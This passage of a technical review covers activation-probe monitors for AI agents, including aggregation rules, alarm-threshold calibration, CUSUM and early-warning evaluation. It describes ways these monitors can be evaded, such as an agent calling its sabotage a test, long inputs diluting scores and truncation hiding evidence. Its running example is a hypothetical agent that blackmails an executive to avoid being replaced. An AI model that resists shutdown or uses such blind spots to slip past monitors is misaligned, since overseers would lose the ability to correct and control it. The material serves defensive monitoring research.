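In one of their examples, a prompt about a jammer, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high score but put most of its attention weight on "research" and "purposes", so it wrongly rated the prompt low-stakes. An agent that describes its sabotage as a test might escape an attention probe in the same way.

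McKenzie and colleagues average the raw totals and then apply the sigmoid, while the reward-hacking monitor applies the sigmoid before averaging. For step 30 of the example, the first order gives 0.136 and the second 0.164, so a threshold set for one will not suit the other.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

McKenzie and colleagues tested no texts longer than 4,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that the rules that do well at such lengths can fail almost completely on long inputs. They were building monitors for Gemini, Google's language model, to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that combined a harmful request with large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

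Averaging scores over every token hides a short request in a long prompt. A 1,000-token request makes up about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so if its tokens all score 0.90 and the rest score 0.10, the mean is only 0.101. Attention can give the request more weight, but the weights add up to 1 and every harmless token takes a small share. For the 40 high-scoring tokens in the example to carry half the weight, each must count 11.5 times as much as an ordinary token within a 500-token step, 749 times as much in the whole run, and about 22,500 times as much in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on short prompts does little to teach a probe to weight tokens that unevenly.

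Kramár and colleagues tried two main remedies. Both first pass each activation through a small neural network, whose output is yₜ. The first, MultiMax, has several heads, each with its own learned list of weights vₖ, and adds up the highest value that each head finds anywhere in the input:

score = Σₖ maxₜ (vₖ · yₜ).

The first design does not average token scores, so extra harmless text cannot lower the result, but it can raise it if one of the added tokens has a stray high score. The second design, a rolling attention probe, takes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and then uses the highest window. Averaging gives some protection against stray tokens, and the short window limits dilution to 10 tokens. McKenzie and colleagues use a longer window of 40 tokens, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses 16.

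The table compares these designs with older ones. The moving-average probe, from earlier work by Cunningham and others, uses α = 0.5 and takes the highest value reached. The harmless multi-turn conversations were about cybersecurity and resembled attacks, which made them hard cases.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
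|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

Rolling attention cut the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3% without any long prompts in its training, and the researchers chose it for their further experiments. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. When trained without them, the ordinary probe missed most long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. This contradicts a statement in the paper that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs. Dilution, which the paper also mentions, explains the results much better.

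The moving-average probe shows what can happen when a probe is trained with one rule and scored with another. The researchers trained it as a mean probe, which probably did little to make its individual token scores reliable, and then scored it by its highest moving average. With α = 0.5, a single token at 0.90 lifts the average in the worked example from 0.10 to 0.50, so this rule is close to taking the maximum token score. The probe caught most attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Similarly, a probe trained with attention and scored with MultiMax missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

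An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, produced designs much like MultiMax. Its best probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. The search used some long prompts to rank its candidates, so this is a weaker test of whether training on short prompts carries over to long ones. The differences among the leading designs were also too small to show which was best.

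These figures are for one choice of threshold. An earlier version of the analysis gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight when setting thresholds, and the rolling attention probe then missed 10.0% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts. On nine tests with no change in length, using a different model, ordinary attention had a slightly higher median AUROC than rolling attention (0.983 vs. 0.979). Rolling attention therefore helps mainly with long inputs, and a monitor that scores one short step at a time needs it less.

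The long-input results are still the best evidence that aggregation can determine whether a monitor works. But those tests used harmful requests from users, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag a model's own output partway through. The attacks in the multi-turn columns may be closer to an agent's run, and even the selected probe missed a quarter of them.

### Covariance, axial attention and an inserted question

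*Telling FIBS* uses four designs for its sabotage and deception probes. All four read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The two simpler designs score a single token at each layer, one with a linear probe and the other with a small neural network, and average the scores over the layers. The other two combine a window of tokens.

The covariance probe joins the activations from all six layers at each token and compresses them to a list of 64 numbers, gₜ. It then measures how these numbers vary together across the n tokens of the window:

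C = (1/n) Σ (gₜ − ḡ)(gₜ − ḡ)ᵀ, where ḡ is the average of the lists.

A mean discards information about how activations vary together. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) at the first token and (−1, −1) at the second in one text, but (1, −1) and then (−1, 1) in another. Both texts average (0, 0), but the covariance is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The probe turns the covariance matrix into 256 learned features, appends 64 averages from a separate compression, and passes all 320 to a linear classifier. Shuffling the tokens' activations would not change the probe's score, so it cannot use their order.

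The axial probe can use the order of the tokens. It is a small four-block transformer, the same type of network as the language model. Each block first combines information across tokens, then across the six layers. When combining across tokens, each position draws only on earlier ones. The score comes from the last token. For the largest Qwen model in the study, the axial probe has about 7.3 million trained parameters, the covariance probe has 3.2 million, and the linear probes together have about 25,000.

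The researchers use these probes together with an inserted question, an idea they credit to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. After each tool call, the monitor appends a user message such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and writes the agent's reply for it, once as "No." and once as "Yes." The probe estimates how likely each reply is to be a falsehood, and the step's score is the difference:

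step score = score after "No." − score after "Yes."

In a hypothetical example, if the probe gives 0.70 after "No." and 0.20 after "Yes.", the step scores the difference, 0.50. If something in the conversation raises the probe's scores to 0.90 and 0.80, the step scores only 0.10. The subtraction removes the part of the probe's score that doesn't depend on the answer.

In these tests the window contains only the question and the reply, so the probe does not average over the step's own tokens. It relies on the question's activations to carry information from the rest of the conversation. This avoids dilution, since the window is equally short at step 3 and step 300.

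The approach has drawbacks for early warning. It yields one score per step, so it can't raise an alarm in the middle of the agent's reasoning. The question is also about what the agent has already done, which suits detection better than prediction. A question about the agent's plans might work earlier, but all three questions the researchers tried were in the past tense.

The third drawback, which is easy to overlook, is that the default chat formats of the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models delete the agent's earlier reasoning when the new user message arrives, including the reasoning in the step being scored. If the 40 high-scoring tokens in step 30 were private reasoning, the probe would never read them. Kimi K3's format keeps earlier reasoning. Anyone building such a monitor should check exactly what text the model receives along with the question.

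### One score for a complete run

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, go to the other extreme and produce a single score for a complete run. They feed the recorded run into a separate model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, so they do not need access to the agent's own activations. In Qwen3-4B they use layer 22 of 36, join the last token's activation to the mean activation over all tokens, and apply a linear probe:

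score = sigmoid(u · [last token, mean] + c).

In validation tests, this combination did better than either part alone in both models. The two plausibly complement each other, since the last token can draw on the whole run while the mean preserves some of what was present during it.

Tests of the probe covered six sets of agent runs, 9,487 in total, with harms such as following instructions planted in a web page or document, leaking private data and acting without permission. The listed hazards do not include resistance to shutdown. The probe's average macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless runs, was 80.7, while the best of three open safety classifiers scored 62.3. When the probe was trained on five of the sets and tested on the sixth, its lead shrank to 1.5 points (62.6 against 61.1). A version that combines many layers kept a lead of 4.6 points. Most of the simpler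 probe's advantage therefore seems to depend on training data that resembles the test data, and such data hardly exists for resistance.

Long runs raise another problem because the method reads at most 16,384 tokens, keeping the beginning and end of anything longer. If it keeps equal parts of each, the 30,000-token example loses tokens 8,193 to 21,808. The replacement notice, the first threat and the blackmail email all fall between tokens 10,500 and 16,500, so the probe would receive none of them. It could still detect later references to the blackmail, but a covert agent might not make any.

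Although the probe was trained on complete runs, it can also score unfinished ones, because activations don't depend on later tokens. Jiao and Anderson tried this on two harmful runs. In one, a user asked for a note about a budget, and the note contained a planted instruction to email the user's search history to an outsider. The score was 0.31 after the user's request, rose to 0.98 when the agent searched for the note, and stayed above the threshold of 0.5 until the agent had sent the email.

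In the other run, a patient asked for help with the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changed them without permission. The score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything. The probe was responding to the topic, although the score would count as an excellent early warning. Jiao and Anderson point out that the same evidence appears in runs where the agent goes on to refuse. Two selected runs cannot show how often this happens, and neither can the six datasets, because they label only whole runs.

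### Matching the rule to the signal

For a brief spike, such as a few sentences of reasoning about blackmail, the maximum of rolling means is a good default. The window should be no longer than the shortest passage the monitor must catch. In the worked example, a 10-token passage raises a 40-token rolling mean only to 0.30. A 10-token window raises the passage's score to 0.90, but also raises a stray token's score from 0.12 to 0.18. An exponential moving average with α around 0.05 reacts slightly faster and needs less memory.

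A sustained state is easier to detect with a mean over each step, or a moving average with a much smaller α. Suppose reading the replacement notice raises the score of every later token from about 0.10 to 0.20, with random noise of 0.15 on each. No single token stands out, and the maximum mostly reflects the noise. Averaging 500 tokens would reduce the noise to about 0.007 if the errors were independent, making the shift obvious. The errors of neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, so the real reduction will be smaller. A sustained shift may also mean only that the agent has read bad news.

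Evidence is hardest to score when it is scattered over several steps. An agent might find proof of the affair at step 22, look up the executive's calendar at step 26 and open a blank email at step 31. Each step is ordinary by itself and scores low, so the average and the maximum are low too. The more promising options read the model after it has processed all three events, either at the last token of each step or through an inserted question. Both fail if the harness has trimmed the earlier steps, and they depend on the model connecting the events internally. None of these studies compared the options on agents that resist shutdown, so a builder with even a small set of such runs should test several rules on them before choosing one.

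## Setting an alarm threshold for a run of many steps

A monitor that scores an agent at every step gets many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step has a probability p of raising one, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 60, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 45%. To keep that chance at 1%, the false alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.017%, or one in 6,000 steps. A monitor that checks each of the run's 30,000 tokens separately would have to raise only about one false alarm per three million tokens to meet the same target.

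| False-alarm rate per step | Run of 10 steps | Run of 60 steps | Run of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 18% |
| 0.017% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

The steps of a real run are not independent, because they share a task and a growing conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the alarm rate per run can therefore be anywhere from p, the rate per step, to np, where n is the number of steps. With a 1% rate per step over 60 steps, the rate per run is 1% if the same runs trigger the alarm at every step, and 60% if no run triggers it more than once. The rate per step is the same in both cases, so a test that reports only that rate doesn't show which one applies.

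*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested language models that checked chains of reasoning for errors one step at a time, with a single flag counting against the whole chain. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound chains, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged 82%. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) proves that, under this rule, checking extra steps that contain little evidence of their own raises detection mainly by allowing more false alarms.

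The right false-alarm rate per run depends on how rare harmful runs are. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% per run. Among 1,000 runs, it raises about 10 false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so 93% of its alarms are false. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), 39% to 58% of the alarms from existing agent monitors were for safe runs. The share would probably be higher in deployment, where harmful runs should be much rarer than in a test set.

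### Calibrating on whole runs

The remedy is to set the threshold using the highest score from each of many harmless runs. A harmless run raises a false alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so no other data are needed. These highest scores already reflect the number of steps in a run and any dependence between steps.

1. Decide what counts as one run, the false-alarm rate α to allow per run, and the risk δ of ending up with a threshold that exceeds it. Common choices are α = 5% and δ = 5%.
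2. Collect harmless runs that played no part in training the probe, with the same model, harness, kinds of task and typical length as in deployment.
3. Apply the finished monitor, including its aggregation rule, to each run and record the highest score it reaches.
4. Sort these maxima and choose a threshold near the top, using the rule below. Raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above it.
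5. Freeze the monitor and test it once on new runs. Report the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm and the share of harmful runs caught.

Step 5 allows only one test because anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results has turned the test runs into calibration runs.

The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest of the n maxima. It fails if more than a share α of all harmless runs would score above it. For that to happen, all n calibration runs must have come from the lower-scoring 1 − α of runs, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^n. Keeping this below δ requires

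n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, this gives a minimum of 29 harmless runs for a 10% rate, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, no finite threshold has the guarantee. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure and sets the threshold to infinity in that case, so the monitor never fires.

The minimum of 59 runs doesn't guarantee any level of recall, because one odd run that scores 0.98 sets the threshold at 0.98. With 93 runs, the threshold can be the second-highest maximum for a 5% rate, so one odd run affects it less.

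The runs used to set the threshold must also be independent. Ten attempts at the same task count as closer to one run than to ten. The runs must also be as long as the runs being monitored. If steps were independent, a threshold that gives a false alarm in 1% of 60-step runs would give one in about 3.3% of 200-step runs.

The calibration set for a resistance alarm should include runs in which the agent had something to resist but did not resist it. If the set contains only ordinary coding work, the threshold may be so low that every agent that reads about its replacement sets off the alarm. Runs without resistance are fairly easy to collect because most models usually comply with shutdown requests. However, trials that share a recorded run are not independent.

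### Four tests of activation alarms

Gao applied this procedure to activation monitors in four settings, none of which concerns resistance, with α set to 5% and 10% at 95% confidence.

The first classifies requests as high-stakes or not, using the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. The second predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B writes its first token, whether the model will refuse a request.

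The third uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in tool results to hijack the agent. The monitor reads a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it receives the planted text and predicts whether the agent will carry out the planted instruction. Gao ran each case ten times, counting it as a false alarm if the monitor raised an alarm on any safe attempt and as caught if it raised one on any unsafe attempt. Some cases had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they counted toward both measures.

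The fourth uses ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent operates customer-management software through a browser. The monitor reads the same Qwen model before each action and predicts whether the task will fail.

The table gives the results for activations alone. "Harmless units" are the independent requests, cases or task templates available for calibration.

| Setting | Harmless units | AUROC | False alarms and recall, 5% setting | False alarms and recall, 10% setting |
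|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean over tokens | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the fourth row, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. The threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases, which hardly affect AUROC. With 100 harmless cases, the threshold for a 5% rate is the second-highest of their maximum scores. If two harmless cases outscored every harmful case, AUROC would fall by only 0.02, but recall would fall to zero.

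The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, since the 0.92 comes from ranking single attempts and the recall is calculated over cases of ten attempts each. Averaging over tokens was also Gao's secondary design, but the primary design, which reads the last token, caught only 2 of the 38.

At the 10% setting, the primary design raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with the visible text did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. So the threshold was probably sound for the calibration cases, and the test cases differed from them. AgentDojo's tasks come in groups with different tools, and Gao used different user tasks for calibration and testing. At the 5% setting, every correct detection came from tasks that use the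 messaging app Slack.

The results depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. When Gao recalibrated the combined monitor on one attempt per case, the false alarm rate at the 10% setting was 11.8%, and recall was 64.3% on only 14 harmful cases. Recall ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts was used. These figures are too unstable to predict how the monitor would perform in ordinary use, where an agent usually tries a task once.

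The monitor failed at an earlier stage on ST-WebAgentBench. The dataset had 2,237 scored actions, but they came from a small number of task templates. Only 23 independent harmless examples were available for calibration, and a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao rightly does not count its false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

Activations did help in the other two cases. Adding them to a text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. At the 10% setting, the gains were smaller: about 8 points for high-stakes requests, which could be chance, and about 4 for refusals. Some refusal requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain remained when Gao tested only on the 762 that did not. Neither monitor reached 80% recall at both settings, a target Gao set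 in advance for this project only.

A further experiment suggests that builders should train a probe for the threshold they intend to use. Gao retrained the refusal probe to separate examples well only at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. But a version for the 5% setting lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, and Gao had already seen the test results, so the idea needs further testing.

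The study has some major limitations. Both agent settings use one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo supplied 38 harmful cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required. The first two settings are reanalyses of benchmarks whose results Gao already knew. A more serious limitation for long runs is that the study scored many steps of each run only on ST-WebAgentBench, where the calibration set was too small. The study gives good reason to distrust AUROC as a guide to alarms, but it doesn't show how well a properly calibrated activation monitor would perform over 60 steps.

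### Risk control

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods for choosing a threshold, both from a family called risk control. The monitor receives a safety signal after each step and raises an alarm the first time the signal falls below the threshold. The signal comes from a separate model that checks the output, but a probe score could be used instead.

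Their first method, conformal risk control, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target ε on average. It chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) × (share of harmless calibration runs that alarm) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 100 harmless runs and a target of 5%, the first method allows four of the runs to raise an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average across the calibration sets the builder might have collected, but any one set can give a higher rate. In this example, the true rate has about a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. The second method, used in Gao's tests, adds a safety margin so that the rate stays within the target with a chosen confidence. Gao's rule allows only one of the 100 runs to raise an alarm, which lowers the chance of exceeding 5% to about 4%.

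The average guarantee needs much less data, at least 19 harmless runs for a 5% false alarm rate and 99 for 1%. But a company that calibrates once and then deploys the monitor has only one calibration set, and the false alarm rate with that set may be higher than the average over all possible sets. The high-confidence version seems better where false alarms are a serious problem.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the average guarantee in practice. Its monitor reads the text of an agent's run and predicts whether the task will fail. The alarm threshold is set from the highest score in each successful run, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. On new runs from four agent benchmarks, between 7% and 13% of successful runs raised an alarm. On τ²-Bench, all 18 trained versions of the monitor exceeded 10%, which could be because they shared an unrepresentative calibration set.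 The deviations from the target were small compared with the doubling on AgentDojo, probably because Huang and colleagues split each benchmark's runs into calibration and test sets without separating the kinds of task.

Schirmer and colleagues tested their methods on wrong answers to maths problems and on harmful replies to users. Both methods kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits. On the maths problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. On FineHarm, a set of single replies, a checker trained to spot harm token by token achieved close to 100% recall. On multi-turn conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, a general-purpose safety classifier's recall stayed below 80%. They also tried using the model's own confidence in its words, which requires no separate checker. On maths problems with a 30% false-alarm target, this signal caught about half of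 the wrong answers, while the separate checker caught more than 90%. Calibration controls false alarms for any signal, but it doesn't make a weak signal better at distinguishing failures from successes.

For comparison, they included the more complex method from Sadhuka and colleagues, which estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one:

Mₜ = p(scores up to step t | failed run) / p(scores up to step t | successful run).

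It raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold, and the preferred version calibrates that threshold on run maxima. In Sadhuka and colleagues' own tests, the ratio was clearly worth the effort. On a question-answering task with a 40% target, it caught 78% of failures with 31% false alarms. Calibrating the checker's raw scores on run maxima caught 36% with 12% false alarms. The uncalibrated raw scores gave 60% false alarms.

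Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller difference. On maths problems, the ratio method caught somewhat more errors, but simple thresholds detected errors earlier. Their measure of delay covers only the errors each monitor caught, so a method that also catches difficult, late errors will look slower. The ratio method also has to learn from failed runs, and Sadhuka and colleagues recommend a few hundred calibration runs in total. Because so few examples of resistance are available, a single threshold is the more practical place to start.

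A builder who worries more about missed sabotage than about interruptions can use risk control to limit missed detections instead. Calibration then requires harmful runs. By the earlier formula, certifying at 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 10% of blackmail runs would take at least 29 independent blackmail runs from the model in question. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on missed errors, false alarms rose.

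One fixed threshold may also suit some parts of a run better than others. If scores for harmless steps tend to rise as the conversation grows, late steps will cause most of the false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot failures, calibrates a threshold that varies over time and still limits the false-alarm rate for the whole run. This limit holds only approximately on tasks outside the calibration set.

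### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A threshold on single steps misses a small but lasting change. Suppose the step scores in the blackmail run are 0.10 through step 29 and 0.35 from step 30 onward. A threshold of 0.5 would never fire despite this change.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for this situation. It keeps a running sum of how far each score exceeds an allowance k, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

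Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), with C₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h. The example below uses k = 0.20 and h = 0.40.

| Step | Score | Score minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 31 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.45 (alarm) |

Step 32 ends at 320 seconds, 8 seconds before the onset and 10 seconds before the email is sent. The delay in steps is roughly h divided by the amount by which the new score exceeds k. A shift to only 0.25 would therefore take eight steps to detect, and a shift to 0.20 or less would never trigger the alarm. A single stray step at 0.55 would set off the simple threshold, but it raises the sum only to 0.35, and the sum falls back to zero over the next four steps.

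The last step at which the sum was zero also gives an estimate of when the change began. In the example this is step 29, which puts the start of the change at step 30. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this method to find where an attacker's text begins within a prompt, based on a model's uncertainty about each token. In its illustrated case, the CUSUM test detected a lasting rise that an average over short windows missed.

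*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to conversations, adding up risk scores over several turns to detect users who gradually talk a model out of its safety rules. It cites a 1986 proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible delay for a given false-alarm rate, but the proof assumes independent scores with known distributions before and after the change, which an agent's run does not provide. *SafeDream* also sets the allowance at the average harmless score. The sum then has no tendency to fall during a harmless conversation, and over a long run noise alone may carry it past the alarm threshold. A safer allowance is about halfway between the average harmless score and the smallest increased average worth detecting.

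Textbook limits are too loose for long agent runs. The standard example in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online statistics textbook, has an allowance of half a standard deviation above the mean and a limit of five standard deviations, which gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms. For a 60-step run, the false-alarm rate is roughly 12%, or about 6% if the monitor watches only for increases. A rate of 1% per run would require an average of about 6,000 steps between false alarms.

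It is better to calibrate the limit on whole runs, as with any other score. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies CUSUM to each healthy run, records the highest sum and sets the limit from those maxima. The monitor uses records such as tool errors and the wording of each step to detect failures such as loops and drifting off the task. Dubey compared it with a method that judges each step by itself, on 1,002 runs with deliberately inserted failures. CUSUM's advantage in detection was 9 points when the run ended within three steps of the failure's onset, 14 points at four to eight steps, and 40 points at nine or more. The two methods also score each step differently, so CUSUM may not account for the whole advantage, but the pattern fits a test that needs time to accumulate evidence.

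CUSUM is therefore a good choice if an agent's scores rise and stay up after it starts considering sabotage, but a poor one if they spike and then return to normal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites a finding of the second pattern in false statements, where a probe detects the first token of the falsehood fairly well (AUROC near 0.8) but the tokens after it hardly at all (near 0.5). Nobody has established which pattern resistance follows. A builder could run CUSUM and a single-step threshold together, provided the false-alarm limit applies to both combined, since two monitors at 1% each can produce a rate of up to 2%.

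### When the model or its tasks change

All these guarantees depend on future harmless runs resembling the calibration runs. Companies often change the model, the tools or the instructions, and any of these changes can shift the scores.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests the model should refuse. He then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes.

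| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes that lost at least 0.05 | Share that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning (training a small set of added weights) | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The losses were larger at strict thresholds. Over all the updates, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by nearly 12 points. Because the false-alarm rate is fixed in this recall comparison, it doesn't show how many extra alarms an unchanged threshold would raise.

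The information usually survived in the activations, but in a slightly different direction from the one the probe read. In a sample of cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that takes less work, which runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its loss or got back above 0.70. The probes read only the last token of a prompt, so the repair still needs testing on agents partway through a run. Even after a successful repair, the builder would have to set the threshold again.

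When Dubey moved a monitor calibrated on healthy runs of Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, with matching tasks and tools, its threshold produced false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Dubey's monitor learns normal behaviour from the calibration runs, so it may be more sensitive to a change of model than a probe whose weights stay fixed.

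When the tasks change, a monitor can still rank runs well even though its alarm threshold no longer works. On a collection of runs from other projects, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at the 5% setting. Many of those runs ended within three steps of the onset, which gave CUSUM little time to detect it. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot control, one monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on the test data.

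After any change to the model, harness, tools or system prompt, it is safest to collect new harmless runs and recalibrate. Between changes, an operator can review a random sample of runs and count the false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were still 1%, five or more false alarms in 100 harmless runs would occur only about 0.3% of the time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests automating this check by running a change detector on the stream of scores from many runs. When the detector fires, the operator should stop relying on the old guarantee until they have a new calibration set.

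## Testing whether an alarm comes before the act

A monitor can stay within its allowed false-alarm rate and still raise every alarm too late. AUROC over whole runs doesn't measure alarm timing. To compute it, a researcher reduces each run to one score, often its highest token score, and checks how often a harmful run outscores a harmless one. The result is the same wherever in the run the highest score occurs.

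Suppose two probes score the 60-step blackmail run. The first peaks at 0.95 in step 30, when the agent first weighs a threat. The second stays at 0.10 until step 34, when the mail server confirms delivery, and then peaks at 0.95. If both probes repeat this on other blackmail runs and stay below 0.40 on harmless ones, both have a perfect AUROC of 1, even though only the first could have raised an alarm in time to stop the email.

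Scoring tokens instead of runs doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the onset is at token 16,400, and 13,600 tokens follow it. If a researcher labels as harmful every token from 256 tokens before the onset to the end of the run, 98% of the harmful tokens come after the onset, so a probe can score well by recognising what comes after it.

De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of three real probes for repetition loops. The first alteration kept the highest token score in each response and set all the others to the minimum. The second shuffled each response's scores among its tokens. Neither changes the highest score, so each probe's AUROC stayed the same, between 0.998 and 0.9998. But the first alarm came before the onset in only 1% to 2% of flagged loops after the first alteration, and in 95% to 96% after the second. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because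 it moves scores from the loop back to the start of the response.

Hospitals have had the same problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely used model from the software company Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had started to test for it or treat it. The model may have been reacting partly to the doctors' suspicions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The alert had a specificity of 95.3%, but its median lead time was 0 minutes.

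### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN, short for pre-onset warning evaluation, that scores alarms by when they come. It needs token scores for a validation set and a separate test set, the onset of every failure in both, and a limit on one kind of error. Their experiments limit the share of healthy responses that raise an alarm.

1. Fix the threshold. Choose the lowest one that keeps false alarms on the validation set within the limit, and leave it unchanged from then on.
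2. Find the first alarm. Run the monitor over each test response and record the first token whose score reaches the threshold.
3. Compare the alarms with the onset, using the measures below.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failing responses that raise an alarm at any point |
| Early-warning rate | Of the failing responses that raise an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset |
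| Lead time | Tokens from the first alarm to the onset (median over failing responses that raise an alarm) |
| Warning coverage | Share of tokens flagged in the 256 tokens before the onset |
| Pre-window coverage | Share of tokens flagged before that 256-token window |

Calibration on run maxima can provide a safety margin that the first step lacks. The thresholds still kept false alarms fairly close to the 5% limit, with between 4.5% and 5.6% of healthy test responses raising an alarm.

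A monitor that rarely fires can still have a high early-warning rate. If a monitor flags 10 of 50 blackmail runs, 8 of them before the onset, its early-warning rate is 80%, but it warned before the onset in only 16% of the blackmail runs. This second figure, the detection rate multiplied by the early-warning rate, matters more to an operator.

Warning coverage can also mislead, because a probe that flags everything covers the whole window. Comparing it with pre-window coverage helps. A probe that flags more tokens as the onset approaches may be picking up a sign of the coming failure, while one that flags the same share throughout is probably responding to something else about the response. The 256-token window is also short for an agent, lasting about five seconds at 50 tokens a second, so a builder should choose a window that matches the time needed to step in.

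### Results on repetition loops

The case study covers Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled ten responses from each model to each of 3,630 prompts on subjects such as maths, code and medicine, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The main test set contained 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral. A judge model marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test sets.

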